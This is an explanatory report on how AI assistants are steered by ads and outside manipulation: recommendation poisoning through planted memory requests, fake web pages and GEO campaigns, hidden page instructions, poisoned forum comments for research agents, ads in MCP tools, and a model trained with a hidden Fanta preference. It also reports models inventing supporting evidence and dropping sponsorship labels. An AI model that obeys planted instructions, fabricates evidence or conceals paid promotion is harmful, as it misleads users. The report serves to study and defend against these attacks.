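Readers preferred unlabelled ads late in the answer, where they blend in with the text, and labelled ads after the answer, where they don't interrupt. They thought they would be most likely to click on an ad placed after the answer, with or without a label.

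A provider that wants to please its users therefore has a reason to mix unlabelled ads into the answer. Labelling the ads removes that reason, because putting them at the end of the answer then suits both readers and advertisers. Labels may protect users by changing where ads appear, even if they do little to counter persuasion. OpenAI's first format, a labelled box below the answer, matches what these readers preferred. Its later test of ads that appear while ChatGPT is still working on a reply is closer to the position they liked least.

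The benchmark contains 18,576 judgments, but they come from only 12 people, all university students or researchers. Their preferences were consistent across sets of conversations, but the public may not share them. They were also judging other people's conversations, and an ad may be more irritating to someone waiting for an answer.

Ai and colleagues tried replacing the readers with eight AI models. When they swapped the order of the two versions, the models contradicted their earlier judgments 31% of the time on average. Nearly all of the models also preferred the ad at the end of the answer, whether or not it had a label. A provider that tested its ads on AI judges instead of people could badly misjudge what users want.

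### Software that looks for ads

Users who overlook ads could use software to detect them. Ordinary ad blockers recognize the web addresses and code that deliver an ad, but an ad inside an assistant's answer is part of the text, so a blocker has to identify it from the words alone.

Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, tested how well ad detectors work when advertisers try to avoid detection. They trained seven detectors on answers from AI search services, about a third of which contained ads that other models had inserted. They then had models write new ads for the same products in four styles, which were either overt or covert and appealed to either emotion or reason. One set of tests also used newer models to write the ads. Covert, rational ads written by newer models were the hardest for most detectors to catch. These ads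 slip a product and a factual reason to buy it into the answer.

| Detector | Finds ads like those in its training | Finds covert, rational ads by newer models |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, labels each word | 99.8% | 98.9% |
| BERT, labels each word | 98.3% | 90.5% |
| MiniLM, compares pairs of sentences | 93.8% | 62.7% |
| Random forest, counts words | 91.4% | 43.0% |
| Support vector machine | 81.2% | 50.8% |

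The best detector performed almost as well after the change of style. The last two detectors, which are the kind that would run easily on a phone, missed about half the ads or more. Overt ads were easier to find than covert ones in all 28 comparisons, significantly so in 26, so an advertiser can evade weak detectors simply by toning down its praise.

False alarms matter more in real use, where hidden ads would presumably be rarer than in the test data. If 100 of 10,000 answers contained a hidden ad, the figures for the ModernBERT detector imply that it would find 99 of the ads and wrongly flag about 22 clean answers. The random forest would find 43 ads and wrongly flag about 530 clean answers, so most users would soon turn it off.

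Even the best result may overstate how well a detector would work on real ads. No public collection of real generated ads exists, so Heineking and colleagues used artificial ones. One model wrote the answer and another inserted the ad, which may have left traces that made the ad easier to detect. An assistant that wrote both together might leave fewer traces.

The larger limitation is that these detectors look for inserted promotions. Much of the persuasion in the book experiment consisted of caveats about rival books and short descriptions of them, which an answer can include without any passage that looks like an ad. Detecting this requires comparing many answers with and without the sponsor, which is work for an auditor rather than a browser extension.

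### Whether users would leave

The share of people who chose sponsored books probably doesn't carry over directly to other purchases. Participants spent no money of their own, and a novel has few specifications to compare. Salvi and colleagues also asked them not to look up the books elsewhere, which is the easiest way to catch a biased recommendation. Someone spending $300 on a vacuum has more reason to check. Real persuasion could also be stronger than in the study, because the study promoted books at random, while a real sponsor would target people likely to want its product.

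Each participant completed a single session. Over months, users could come to trust an assistant more and buy more of what it promotes, or they could learn from disappointing purchases. But people who buy a book or a vacuum may never find out that a better choice existed.

The most important number missing from the provider's calculation is λ, the share of users who leave after noticing the steering. The experiment let participants who learned about the steering give up the book, but it did not test whether they would give up the assistant. The nearest evidence comes from a study of flattery, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026). Participants talked with a chatbot about a dispute they had been in, and the chatbot had instructions to treat their behaviour as reasonable. Some of them saw a warning about its flattery. The warning slightly lowered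 their trust and how likely they said they were to come back, but it had little effect on how far the chatbot influenced them. If warnings about sponsors work the same way, a provider that used them would lose some users and do little to protect those who stayed.

Whether people say they would use an assistant again is also a poor guide to whether they will. A better test would tell participants that the assistant had steered them, then give them another shopping task and let them choose between the same assistant and an unfamiliar one. Repeating the test with people who had used the first assistant for months would show how much harder stored preferences and habit make it to switch.

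## Outside businesses that steer assistants they do not own

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were putting hidden requests into the "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Someone who clicked got a summary, but their assistant also received a request to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft calls the practice AI recommendation poisoning. Its security researchers examined links to AI assistants that appeared in email over 60 days and found more than 50 different requests from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance and legal services.

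All 31 businesses were legitimate, and one sold security products. They didn't need much skill, because free software adds such summary buttons to a website. Users had no reason to suspect that the buttons did anything besides summarize.

### Why a planted memory lasts

A note in an assistant's memory can influence any later conversation on the subject, while a false web page influences an answer only if the assistant's search returns it. OpenAI's rule that text from web pages has no authority gives little protection against such notes, because the request to save one reaches the assistant as if the user had typed it.

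Some of the requests Microsoft found contained whole passages of marketing copy. In others, companies asked the assistant to trust an entire website, which could unintentionally lead it to trust what strangers write in any comment section there.

Microsoft counted attempts but did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the note, or whether any recommendation changed as a result. It said only that the effect varied between assistants and over time. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong cloud supplier is invented. The count of 31 companies, however, is probably too low, because it covers only links that passed through email.

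In response, Microsoft filters known attack patterns, separates the user's instructions from outside content, monitors for new attacks and lets users view and delete what Copilot remembers. In several cases, it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. That is encouraging, but Microsoft did not say how often attacks succeeded before or after the changes.

Microsoft also advises users to ask the assistant why it recommends something. This may expose crude manipulation, but an assistant can produce convincing reasons for a bad recommendation. A better safeguard might be for the assistant to ask the user before storing anything that came with a link.

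### From clear writing to invented products

Most outside businesses try to influence assistants through web pages. According to Yicai Global's *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks*, the research firm iiMedia put China's generative engine optimization (GEO) industry at 34.9 billion yuan ($5.1 billion) in 2025, up 67% in a year, and forecast 94.2 billion yuan for 2026. These figures don't separate honest work, such as making a product page easier to quote, from deception.

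Many companies publish a list of the best products in their field and put their own first. Ray's *Is Google Finally Cracking Down on Self-Promotional Listicles?* describes this as one of the most common ways to gain visibility in AI search. A person who reads "The 10 best vacuum cleaners" on a manufacturer's own blog can see who wrote it and discount the ranking. But if an assistant repeats the ranking without naming its source, the reader loses that clue.

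Other sellers disguise the source of their promotion. The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) describes a boiler manufacturer in Qingdao that bought a six-month GEO package. During that time, several assistants put the company at the top when users asked for boiler recommendations. The method was to generate articles about boilers with AI and post them through thousands of accounts. The company's boilers were real, but the articles only appeared to show independent writers agreeing with each other.

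A single made-up web page can change what assistants say about a subject if nobody else has written about it. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain describes spending 20 minutes on an article that ranked technology reporters by how many hot dogs they could eat. He put himself first and cited a championship that doesn't exist. Within a day, ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating his ranking, though they sometimes noted that it might be a joke. Anthropic's Claude did not treat the ranking as real.

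Germain's test was easy because no honest page competed with his. China's state broadcaster, CCTV, ran a harder test for its consumer rights programme on March 15, 2026. At its request, an industry insider invented a fitness wristband, the Apollo-9, with "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black hole-level battery life". He used GEO software that anyone could buy online. Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) reports that he generated more than ten fake articles, and that two AI models ranked the wristband highly within days. According to The Star, even users who asked only for a smart wristband were recommended the Apollo-9, in a market full of real products.

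A day after the broadcast, some users still got recommendations for the Apollo-9. By March 19, when The Star published its report, most chatbots responded that it wasn't real. The providers corrected the answers about this product because it had been on national television. Ordinary fake reviews don't get that attention. J.C. Penney's bought links also went unnoticed until a newspaper investigated them.

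The firms that CCTV exposed were selling placement openly. China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026) gives prices from 3,600 to 32,800 yuan ($520 to about $4,800) for three months. One provider said it had served more than 200 clients in a year and guaranteed a place in the top three on any AI platform. CCTV's demonstration does not prove that the firm could keep that guarantee.

Governments have a reason to use similar methods. Many researchers suspect that the operators of Pravda, a network of pro-Russian websites, are writing for AI systems, because the network publishes huge numbers of articles but has few human readers. In early 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten chatbots on false claims the network had spread and found that the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time. *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found a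 much lower rate. The four chatbots it tested repeated disinformation in 5% of their answers and referred to Pravda sites in 8%, usually with a warning that the source was disputed.

Some of NewsGuard's questions assumed the false claim was true, which partly explains its higher figure. Alyukov and colleagues attribute most of the references they found to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. A data void is also the most likely reason that Germain's hot dog article worked so well.

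China's government worries about this kind of foreign influence, and state media have linked AI poisoning to attacks by hostile forces. The China Media Project argues that the state's own political control over the output of Chinese models is a more insidious form of manipulation.

### How many false pages it takes

Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, measured how easily invented products get into recommendations. For their benchmark, FORGE, they chose 225 real products in 15 categories and saved ten search results for a shopping question about each. They then replaced the main brand name on some of the pages with an invented one and changed nothing else, so any recommendation of the invented brand had to come from the altered pages.

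When the top three pages were altered, the 12 models recommended the invented brand in 13.3% to 73.8% of cases, averaging 42.7%. When they recommended it, they ranked it first 57% of the time. More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 3 Flash recommended the brand in 13% of cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 40% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 48%.

A single altered page fooled the two most vulnerable models 27% of the time when it was the first search result. In second to tenth place, it worked 1% to 4% of the time. These single-page tests covered only six open-weight models and three categories of digital products, so the 27% should not be compared directly with the 73.8%. In the same three categories, altering the top three pages fooled the two most vulnerable models about 58% and 64% of the time.

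A seller therefore has to take the first place in the search results or several of the top ones. FORGE doesn't measure how hard that is, because Luo and Chen altered pages that already ranked well. But for 52% of the questions, the first result came from a forum, blog platform or similar site where almost anybody can post.

The results also depended heavily on the category:

| Category | Invented brand recommended (average of 12 models) |
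|---|---|
| Phones and computers | 23% |
| Home appliances | 30% |
| Skincare | 57% |
| Dietary supplements | 60% |
| Restaurants | 82% |

Luo and Chen attribute this to what the models learned in training. When they asked models for recommendations without any search results, the brands recommended agreed more in some categories than in others. Invented brands had less success in the categories with more agreement (a correlation of −0.65). A vacuum maker is better protected than a restaurant because the models have learned the names of the established vacuum brands. This also makes it harder for an honest new vacuum maker to be recommended, because the models haven't learned its name either.

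Luo and Chen turned reasoning on and off in two fairly small open-weight models and found that the models recommended the invented brand more often with it on, by 18 and 9 percentage points. The result may not hold for the largest models. The six open-weight models sometimes identified the invented brand and rejected it, and in those cases their reasoning was about six times as long as usual. So a little reasoning may make a model focus on a false product without detecting that it is false, while longer reasoning sometimes detects it.

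Some models also made up evidence. When asked about screen protectors, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro recommended an invented brand and supported it with phrases about drop tests and recommendations in technical communities. None of the altered pages contained those phrases. A confident explanation is therefore poor evidence that a recommendation is sound, and a seller who plants a name may get more persuasive advertising than they wrote.

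FORGE is a demanding test in one respect, because the praise on the altered pages came from genuine reviews of a good product and nothing on them contradicted the new name. A careful person who read only those ten pages might be fooled too, but would be less likely to invent the drop tests. An assistant could also say that it knows nothing else about the brand.

### Real products with a hidden flaw

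More often, a seller has a real product that doesn't quite suit the buyer. In *SafeGEO*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 600 shopping questions about products such as air purifiers, headphones and office chairs. For each question, they picked products that were worse than the best match and rewrote one page the seller would control. The rewritten page might claim a feature the product lacks, leave out a limitation, or present itself as an independent buyer's guide. All the other pages stayed truthful.

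Suppose someone with an allergy needs a vacuum with a sealed filter. Vacuum A's maker writes that the filter is sealed, but an independent test in the same set of pages found that it leaks. The assistant can rule out A by comparing the two pages.

The models mostly failed to do this. The table shows how often the flawed product reached the top three when the seller's page was truthful, when it was manipulative, and when it was manipulative but the best defence that Wen and colleagues tried was in place. The figures for manipulative pages are averages over eight realistic kinds of rewriting.

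| Model | Truthful page | Manipulative page | With best defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3% | 80% | 50% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 8% | 78% | 39% |
| Devstral Small 2 | 13% | 91% | 73% |

The truthful page had the same format and almost the same length as the manipulative one, so the content must have caused the difference. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a larger model, did only slightly better, and its rate rose from 5% to 73%. In the worst combination, manipulation raised the rate by 83.2 percentage points.

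The best defence made the model list the evidence for and against each important claim before ranking anything. In the vacuum example, it would have to note that the maker calls the filter sealed and that a test found a leak. This worked better than asking for reasons alongside the recommendation, which helped one model, made the other two slightly worse and often lowered the quality of the ranking. A model that has to justify its choice may just cite the seller's page.

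Filtering out instructions to the model changed the rate by no more than about three points, because most of the manipulative pages contained no instructions to filter. A provider could therefore solve prompt injection completely and still have an assistant that relies on false product pages.

Similar instructions to be sceptical had opposite effects in the two benchmarks. They cut the flawed products' success by 3 to 15 points in SafeGEO but raised the invented brands' success in FORGE by 10.5 points on average, and by 44 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The most likely explanation is that SafeGEO's pages contained evidence against the false claim and FORGE's did not. Without such evidence, telling a model to examine a claim may only make it focus on the claim more.

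Generic praise can raise a product in a model's ranking without any false claim. Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *ANTIDOTE*, found that only about a fifth of the review text they sampled from two Chinese shopping platforms said anything about a product's concrete features. When they added more generic praise to the reviews of the product a model had ranked last, the product moved up, and more praise moved it further. Their defence keeps only statements about specific features and counts repeated ones once, so a hundred reviews that call a vacuum "amazing" would be discarded. But it doesn't check whether statements are true, so a false statement about the vacuum's noise level would be kept.

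### One comment, many reports

Deep-research agents run dozens of searches and write a long report with citations. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) found that they keep returning to the same few pages, so reading more may not make them harder to manipulate. Across 176 questions on 11 topics, sites with user-written content such as Reddit and YouTube supplied 17% to 23% of the pages that three open-source agents retrieved. One agent retrieved the same video for 11 different product-comparison questions.

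Zhang and colleagues tested what would happen if someone added a sentence to the most frequently used page on a topic. The sentence promoted something invented, such as a Mexican restaurant in Austin. They changed only the copy that the agent received, not the real website. When agents retrieved the page, 38% to 51% of their reports mentioned the invented item. Across all questions, including those where agents didn't retrieve the page, the rate was 22% to 37%.

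The topic mattered here too. When two of the agents had retrieved the altered page, they mentioned the invention in 89% and 70% of their reports on brunch questions, respectively, but in only 14% and 18% of their reports on product comparisons, although the product figures rest on few cases.

All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, and a newer one might be harder to steer. Zhang and colleagues also assumed that moderators would leave the comment up and that a search engine would index it. They did not attack commercial agents, because that would have meant putting false content on the real web. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations they counted from Google's Gemini Deep Research, but only 0.4% of those from OpenAI's Deep Research.

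After an early version of the paper came out, moderators of a Reddit community about medical supplements said people were already trying this on them, and changed how they moderated. Zhang and colleagues then ran a further test with 460 questions based on posts in such communities. In 10% of its reports, one of the agents recommended a compound that does not exist. Someone who takes a compound on such advice could lose much more than the price of a vacuum, and may never learn that the advice came from the seller.

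### Why sellers join in

Honest sellers also have a reason to manipulate assistants. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* that four older models largely kept the order in which a shop's search listed its products, so the last products had almost no chance of being recommended. Adding text to those products' listings could move most of them to first place. A small maker with a good vacuum may see this as the only way to compete.

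A business can get an assistant to recommend its product more often by hiding instructions on its web page, but the advantage disappears if its rivals do the same. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) showed this on Microsoft's Bing Copilot and on Perplexity in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*. They published web pages for invented cameras and hid instructions on some of them. One such page raised its camera's recommendation rate from 34% to 59%, about the same as the rate for cameras from brands such as Nikon.

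Nestaas and colleagues then had four invented products compete, which produced a prisoner's dilemma. Each product did better by adding hidden instructions, however many of the others already had them, but as more products added them, all of them got fewer recommendations than if none had. When several pages contained conflicting instructions, Claude 3 Opus often refused to recommend anything.

The models in that experiment are old, and Nestaas and colleagues pointed the assistants at their own website to make sure that they read the pages. But the incentive does not depend on those details. The founder of one of the firms exposed by CCTV described it when he said that his clients hope others will refrain from poisoning AI "even as they themselves do it".

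Rivals who compete repeatedly can sometimes refrain from manipulation, because each knows that the other will retaliate. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (Hu, 2025) models this with two sellers who decide in every period whether to manipulate the search engine. Restraint is more likely if manipulation is expensive and the sellers care about future profits. But Hu finds that making manipulation less effective can sometimes encourage it.

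An invented example with similar features shows why. Two vacuum makers equally share a monthly profit of $100,000. Manipulation costs $4,000 a month. If only one maker's attempt works, that maker takes the whole market. If both work, they cancel out, but half the customers stop using the assistant and the market shrinks to $50,000. Once one maker starts, the other does the same the following month.

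| Chance that an attempt works | Gain in the first month | Loss in each later month | Months of retaliation that cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $41,000 | $24,250 | 1.7 |
| 50% | $21,000 | $10,250 | 2.0 |
| 10% | $1,000 | $4,250 | 0.2 |

At a 90% success rate, a maker that weighs the first month against the next two would refrain from manipulation, because two months of retaliation would cost it $48,500. At 50%, the same maker would go ahead, because retaliation would cost only $20,500. A defence that lowers the success rate from 90% to 50% therefore weakens the deterrent by making retaliation less damaging, while one that lowers it to 10% removes almost all the temptation to manipulate.

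This paradox probably matters little in practice, because it applies only where sellers are still holding back from manipulation. In Hu's model, each seller can see exactly what the other does, while a real vacuum maker can't easily tell whether a rival ranks well because of manipulation or good reviews. Real markets also have many sellers, and one that plans to disappear after a few months has no future profits to protect. Where most sellers already manipulate, a partial defence reduces the damage.

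Making manipulation more expensive is the safer approach. In the example with a 50% success rate, any penalty that adds more than $21,000 to the expected monthly cost makes manipulation unprofitable even for a maker that expects no retaliation.

### What providers do about it

Google has the best-developed rules, because it can extend the ones it wrote for search spam. On May 15, 2026, it clarified that its spam policies cover AI Overviews and AI Mode, as PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) reported. Google now counts "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" as spam. It also bans hidden text, and it may lower the ranking of sites that break its rules or remove them from results.

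The change came three months after Germain's experiment and clarified existing rules without adding new ones. Later in May, *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) reported on a BBC investigation that had found misleading pages influencing AI Overviews and other major chatbots. When Germain wrote his original article, Google told him that its ranking systems kept results "99% spam-free". Even if true, that figure is less reassuring for an AI answer than for a page of results, because one false page ranked first can be enough to make the answer wrong.

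There is some indirect evidence that Google can penalize manipulation. Ray found that several software companies lost 30% to 50% of their visibility in Google's search results in January 2026, according to Search Engine Land's *Google may be cracking down on self-promotional ‘best of’ listicles*. Many of them had published lists that ranked their own products first. Google has not confirmed that the lists were the reason, and the companies may have had other things in common. The losses were also in search visibility, not in recommendations from assistants, although an assistant that relies on Google's results would retrieve less about these companies.

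A lower ranking hurts a software company that depends on Google for customers much more than a firm that posts through thousands of throwaway accounts. Google's rule against borrowing an established site's reputation does not apply to forums and comment sections, the kinds of pages that Zhang and colleagues found so useful to manipulators. In the European Economic Area, Google no longer imposes the usual penalty for breaking that rule and may only rank the offending pages separately from the rest of the site.

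Providers can also change which sources their assistants rely on. Luo and Chen tried putting news sites and brands' own pages first, shops next and user-written pages last. This helped all six models they tested, but it lowered the average success rate of invented brands only from 50% to 42%. Stricter filters worked much better against invented brands but were useless for shopping. One filter, which allowed only brands the model would have named without searching, blocked the invented brand in 95% of cases but also removed about two thirds of the legitimate recommendations.

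Blocking user-written pages altogether may harm an assistant's reports less than it seems. When Zhang and colleagues did this to one agent, the score an automated grader gave its reports fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They warn that such scores miss much of what ordinary people's experience adds. Someone who has owned a vacuum for three years knows things that its maker won't publish. Detecting planted comments is harder than blocking the pages, because planted comments read more smoothly than genuine ones. A filter that removes odd-looking text would therefore delete genuine comments and keep the planted ones.

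All of these defences favour established sources. They would protect shoppers from the Apollo-9, but they also make it harder for a new company to get a recommendation honestly, which gives it more reason to cheat or to buy an ad.

Courts can act against the businesses that supply the tools. According to the OECD's *China's First AI-Generated Fake Review Case Ruled* (2026), a court in Hangzhou found that two companies had competed unfairly by offering AI software that wrote fake recommendations for a social media platform. It ordered them to stop and to pay 100,000 yuan. The order to stop probably matters more than the money, because a GEO firm with 200 clients would take in 720,000 yuan by selling each of them the cheapest three-month package that CCTV's investigation found.

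## Ads in third-party tools and in open-weight models

OpenAI sets the rules for ads in ChatGPT, and Google can demote pages that manipulate its answers. But when an assistant calls a tool that another company runs, no single company controls the whole path from the advertiser to the user. The same is true of a small app that uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The app's owner, the company that hosts the model and the model's developer can each change what the app recommends.

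### How common ads are in tools

Assistants reach many outside tools through MCP servers, programs that offer services such as price searches or hotel bookings. The servers' results go straight into the text the model reads. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) measured how often those results contain ads.

The researchers collected server addresses from public sources, including ad networks' documentation, software registries, security certificate logs, directories of MCP servers, and settings files on GitHub. They found 332,130 addresses, of which 101,363 responded without a login on November 12, 2026, and listed what they offered. The researchers sent test questions written by a language model to more than 355,000 tools that only read data. They searched the responses for signs of advertising, such as "sponsored" labels and affiliate codes, and had language models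 judge the most likely ads and samples of the remaining responses. They did not open any links in the responses, because clicks could have cost advertisers money.

Ads turned out to be rare. Only 579 of the open servers (0.57%) showed evidence of them, and 226 returned ads during the tests. There are already 173 ad networks aimed at AI agents, but only ten servers named one in their descriptions. On 117 of the 226 servers, the operators had inserted the ads themselves, mostly as affiliate links. (These counts come from the paper's introduction. A later section has 116 servers instead of 117.)

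The true share could be higher, because nearly 160,000 addresses required a login and the two largest directories blocked the researchers' crawler. The census also counts unused and popular servers equally, so it doesn't measure how often people encounter these ads. The researchers couldn't tell who had inserted about 42% of the ads, so networks may be responsible for more of them than the researchers could identify.

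Few of the ads disclosed much:

| What the ad disclosed | Share of 6,499 ads |
|---|---|
| The advertiser's name | 30.0% |
| The commercial relationship | 28.7% |
| An explicit "sponsored" label | 9.3% |
| Separation from unpaid results | 6.5% |
| Why the user got this ad | 5.5% |
| None of these | 42.2% |

Many tools matched their ads to the user's request, but none of them adjusted its ad labels to the request. When the researchers repeated a question, they got almost the same ads. When they kept the topic but changed the intent, for example by adding a wish to buy, the ads were substantially different. Someone ready to buy a vacuum may therefore see different paid links from someone who only wants to know how vacuums work, without any clearer warning that the links are ads.

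The links reveal little, since 64.9% hid their destination, most often behind a redirect on the operator's own website. Ordinary ad blockers wouldn't help much either, because EasyList, a widely used list of web addresses that deliver ads, matched only 4.5% of the links.

### From the tool to the user

Lulu Ads, one of the 173 networks, documents how its ads travel. Suppose a price-search tool for vacuum cleaners has joined it:

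1. A user asks an assistant for a vacuum under $300, and the model calls the tool.
2. The tool looks up prices and sends the network a few details of the request, such as the search term and the country.
3. The network returns the word "Sponsored", a line of advertising and a link. The tool attaches them to its results.
4. The model reads the results and the ad together and writes an answer.
5. If the user follows the link and buys, the advertiser pays a commission. The tool's operator gets 70% of it and the network keeps 30%.

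In a text-only app, the user sees only what the model writes in step 4. The network doesn't instruct the model to show the ad. Skybridge, which makes software for building such tools, likewise tells developers that the model decides on its own. This is better than having a tool order the model to promote a vacuum, which would be prompt injection. But it also means the model can mention the vacuum and leave out the word "Sponsored".

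A label can also disappear before the model reads it. When Lulu Ads tested its system with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, the software never passed a boxed version of the ad to the model. It did pass on a plainer version, which the model reported as sponsored in all three trials. In another set-up, the boxed ad reached the model without any ordinary results, and the model warned the user in all three trials that the ad looked like a prompt injection.

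Three trials by a company that sells the ads can't show how often assistants keep the ad labels in their answers, and Pouryousef and colleagues did not check what happened to the ads after the tools returned them. The closest evidence is the flight-booking experiment, in which most models usually did not disclose the sponsorship, but those models had instructions to favour sponsors.

The tool's operator has no financial reason to make sure the label reaches the buyer. It earns the same commission whether or not the buyer knew about the ad, and labelling may lose it business. In *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026), models chose between two tools that took the same inputs, one with a more promotional description. Adding a sponsored label to that tool cut its share of the choices by 26 to 34 percentage points for four of the models. At that rate, a tool chosen for 80 of every 100 requests would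 drop to about 50.

### A mark that doesn't depend on the model

Pouryousef and colleagues propose a standard mark for each paid item in an MCP result. It would label the item as an ad and give the advertiser, the reason the tool selected it, the commercial relationship and the link's destination. The assistant's app would read the mark directly from the tool's result and display it, whatever the model wrote. If the model called vacuum A an excellent choice for pet hair, the app could still show "Ad from A's maker" next to it. The researchers want the mark in MCP itself because operators insert so many of the ads, and a standard that only ad networks adopted would miss those ads.

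Displaying the proposed mark is feasible. Lulu Ads already offers a card with a fixed "Sponsored" label that the tool's content can't remove, and reports that the card works in Claude and ChatGPT. The proposed mark would extend this labeling beyond Lulu's network to everyone's ads.

It is harder to get operators to fill in the mark honestly. An app could catch some who don't, because about 42% of the ad links contained a visible affiliate code. But 41% went through a redirect on the operator's own website, where the app can detect that the link leads elsewhere but not who pays. The app would also have to connect the mark to the right words. If the model praises vacuum A in one paragraph and the label appears under a list of links, readers may not realize that the praise came from an ad.

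*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) points out that companies that make assistants have little incentive to pass on these ads from other companies when they compete with their own revenue. OpenAI sells ads itself, and its *Plugin guidelines* ban them from the tools in ChatGPT's directory. Anthropic has a similar rule for Claude's directory but sells no ads, so protecting revenue can't be the only motive for such a ban.

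Most of the operators who inserted their own ads used affiliate links, which neither company's rules mention. The bans also discourage operators from using the mark, because anyone who marked an ad would be admitting to a violation. The mark would be more useful for tools outside the directories. Users can connect these tools themselves, and no ban covers them.

### Ads in small apps

Most of the 173 networks don't involve tools, and 107 place ads only in chat apps and similar programs. One of these, Koah, raised $20.5 million in February 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Koah raises $20.5M to scale its ‘Adsense for AI’ platform across apps* (2026). Its chief executive, Nic Baird, argues that subscriptions can't keep up with the cost of running models. In TechCrunch's *Koah raises $5M to bring ads into AI apps*, he gave the example of an app with millions of users in Latin America who won't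 pay $20 a month but cost as much to serve as anyone else. OpenAI makes much the same argument for ads in ChatGPT, but it is stronger for a small developer with no other income.

ContentGrip's *Koah raises $20.5M Series A led by Theory Ventures* reports that Koah's network has over 2 million monthly users and has shown 35 million ads across 350 million queries, or one ad for every ten queries. The coverage doesn't identify the models behind the apps in the network. An open-weight model is an obvious choice for a developer with little money, but an app that pays OpenAI for its model can join the same network.

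A small app has much less to lose than ChatGPT if it slants its answers. Suppose it expects to earn only $3 from each user in future, while slanting an answer still brings in $1.75, as in the earlier example. If every user noticed and a fifth of them left, the app would lose 60 cents in future earnings per slanted answer. People probably abandon a small app more readily than ChatGPT, but even if four fifths of those who noticed left, slanting would be profitable as long as fewer than 73% of users noticed.

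Some ad networks offer these apps ads that influence the answer itself, which no major provider openly sells. Affinity's *Contextual Weaving Format* is a sample specification for working a brand into a model's reply. It supplies selling points and words to include, and it lists "sponsored", "advertisement" and "paid promotion" as words to avoid. A developer who followed the sample exactly would produce an unlabeled ad. Affinity advises against using the format for medical, legal or financial questions, and suggests that app owners consider telling users about the advertising. Affinity's page doesn't show that any app has adopted the format.

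### Who can change an open-weight model

An open-weight model usually passes through several companies before it reaches a user, and each has a different way to add a commercial or political preference:

| Who | How they can add it | What outsiders can compare |
|---|---|---|
| The original developer | Through the original training | The model with other developers' models |
| Someone who alters the model | By training a downloaded copy further | The altered copy with the original |
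| The company that hosts it | By running an altered copy or a different model, or adding a hidden system prompt | The hosted answers with those of a downloaded copy |

The best evidence that open-weight models can carry a preference from their original developer concerns politics. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a US government study from September 2025, found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek V3.1 did so in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones on one set of questions, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. The US government has an interest in this result, and its announcement quotes the commerce secretary calling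 reliance on foreign AI dangerous. But the weights are public, so others can test the finding.

A preference may also appear in only one language. NIST found that another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. An auditor who tested it only in English would have missed most of the censorship.

Anyone with enough computing power can alter a downloaded model and publish the result. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) counts more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on the sharing site Hugging Face. People make such copies for ordinary reasons, such as shrinking a model or adapting it to a trade, and nothing suggests that many contain hidden advertising. But once a model is released, its developer can't see what others do to it or withdraw it, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes.

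Users may not know which model they are using. In March 2026, after press and user reports, the developer of Kimi confirmed that the coding company Cursor had built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5. According to the statement, quoted in Willison (2026), Cursor trained the model further and used another company, Fireworks, to run it. The partnership was authorized, and nobody has accused any of the three companies of slanting the model, but a user who suspected a slant would see only Cursor's name.

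### Why inspection misses a hidden preference

A model's parameters are billions of unlabelled numbers, so an auditor looking for a commercial preference mostly has to question the model. This works badly if the auditor doesn't know what to ask about. The government testers knew to ask about Chinese politics, but a commercial preference could involve any product, and the model could behave normally on every other subject.

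In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) trained a small open-weight model to favour the soft drink Fanta when a conversation turned to drinks. Reading the training data would not have exposed the preference, because the text had nothing to do with drinks. Two automated auditors then questioned the model with no hint about the subject. One found the preference in 33% of its sessions and the other in 17%.

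If each audit session has a 33% chance of success, ten sessions have a 98% chance of at least one success. But the auditor may also raise false suspicions in those sessions, and someone who doesn't know the answer can't tell which suspicion is right. Talaei and colleagues therefore judge their auditors by the share of sessions that succeed.

The researchers got much better results by comparing the altered model with the original. They attached a small add-on to the original and trained the add-on to make the original imitate the altered copy. The add-on was too small to learn every difference, so it mainly learned the strongest and most consistent one. With it attached, the original model brought up Fanta even in unrelated conversations, and the auditors' success rates rose to 100% and 67%. The method did less well on a preference for owls, where the better auditor improved from 37% to 70%.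 It also requires a trustworthy original, so it can't find a preference that the original developer put there.

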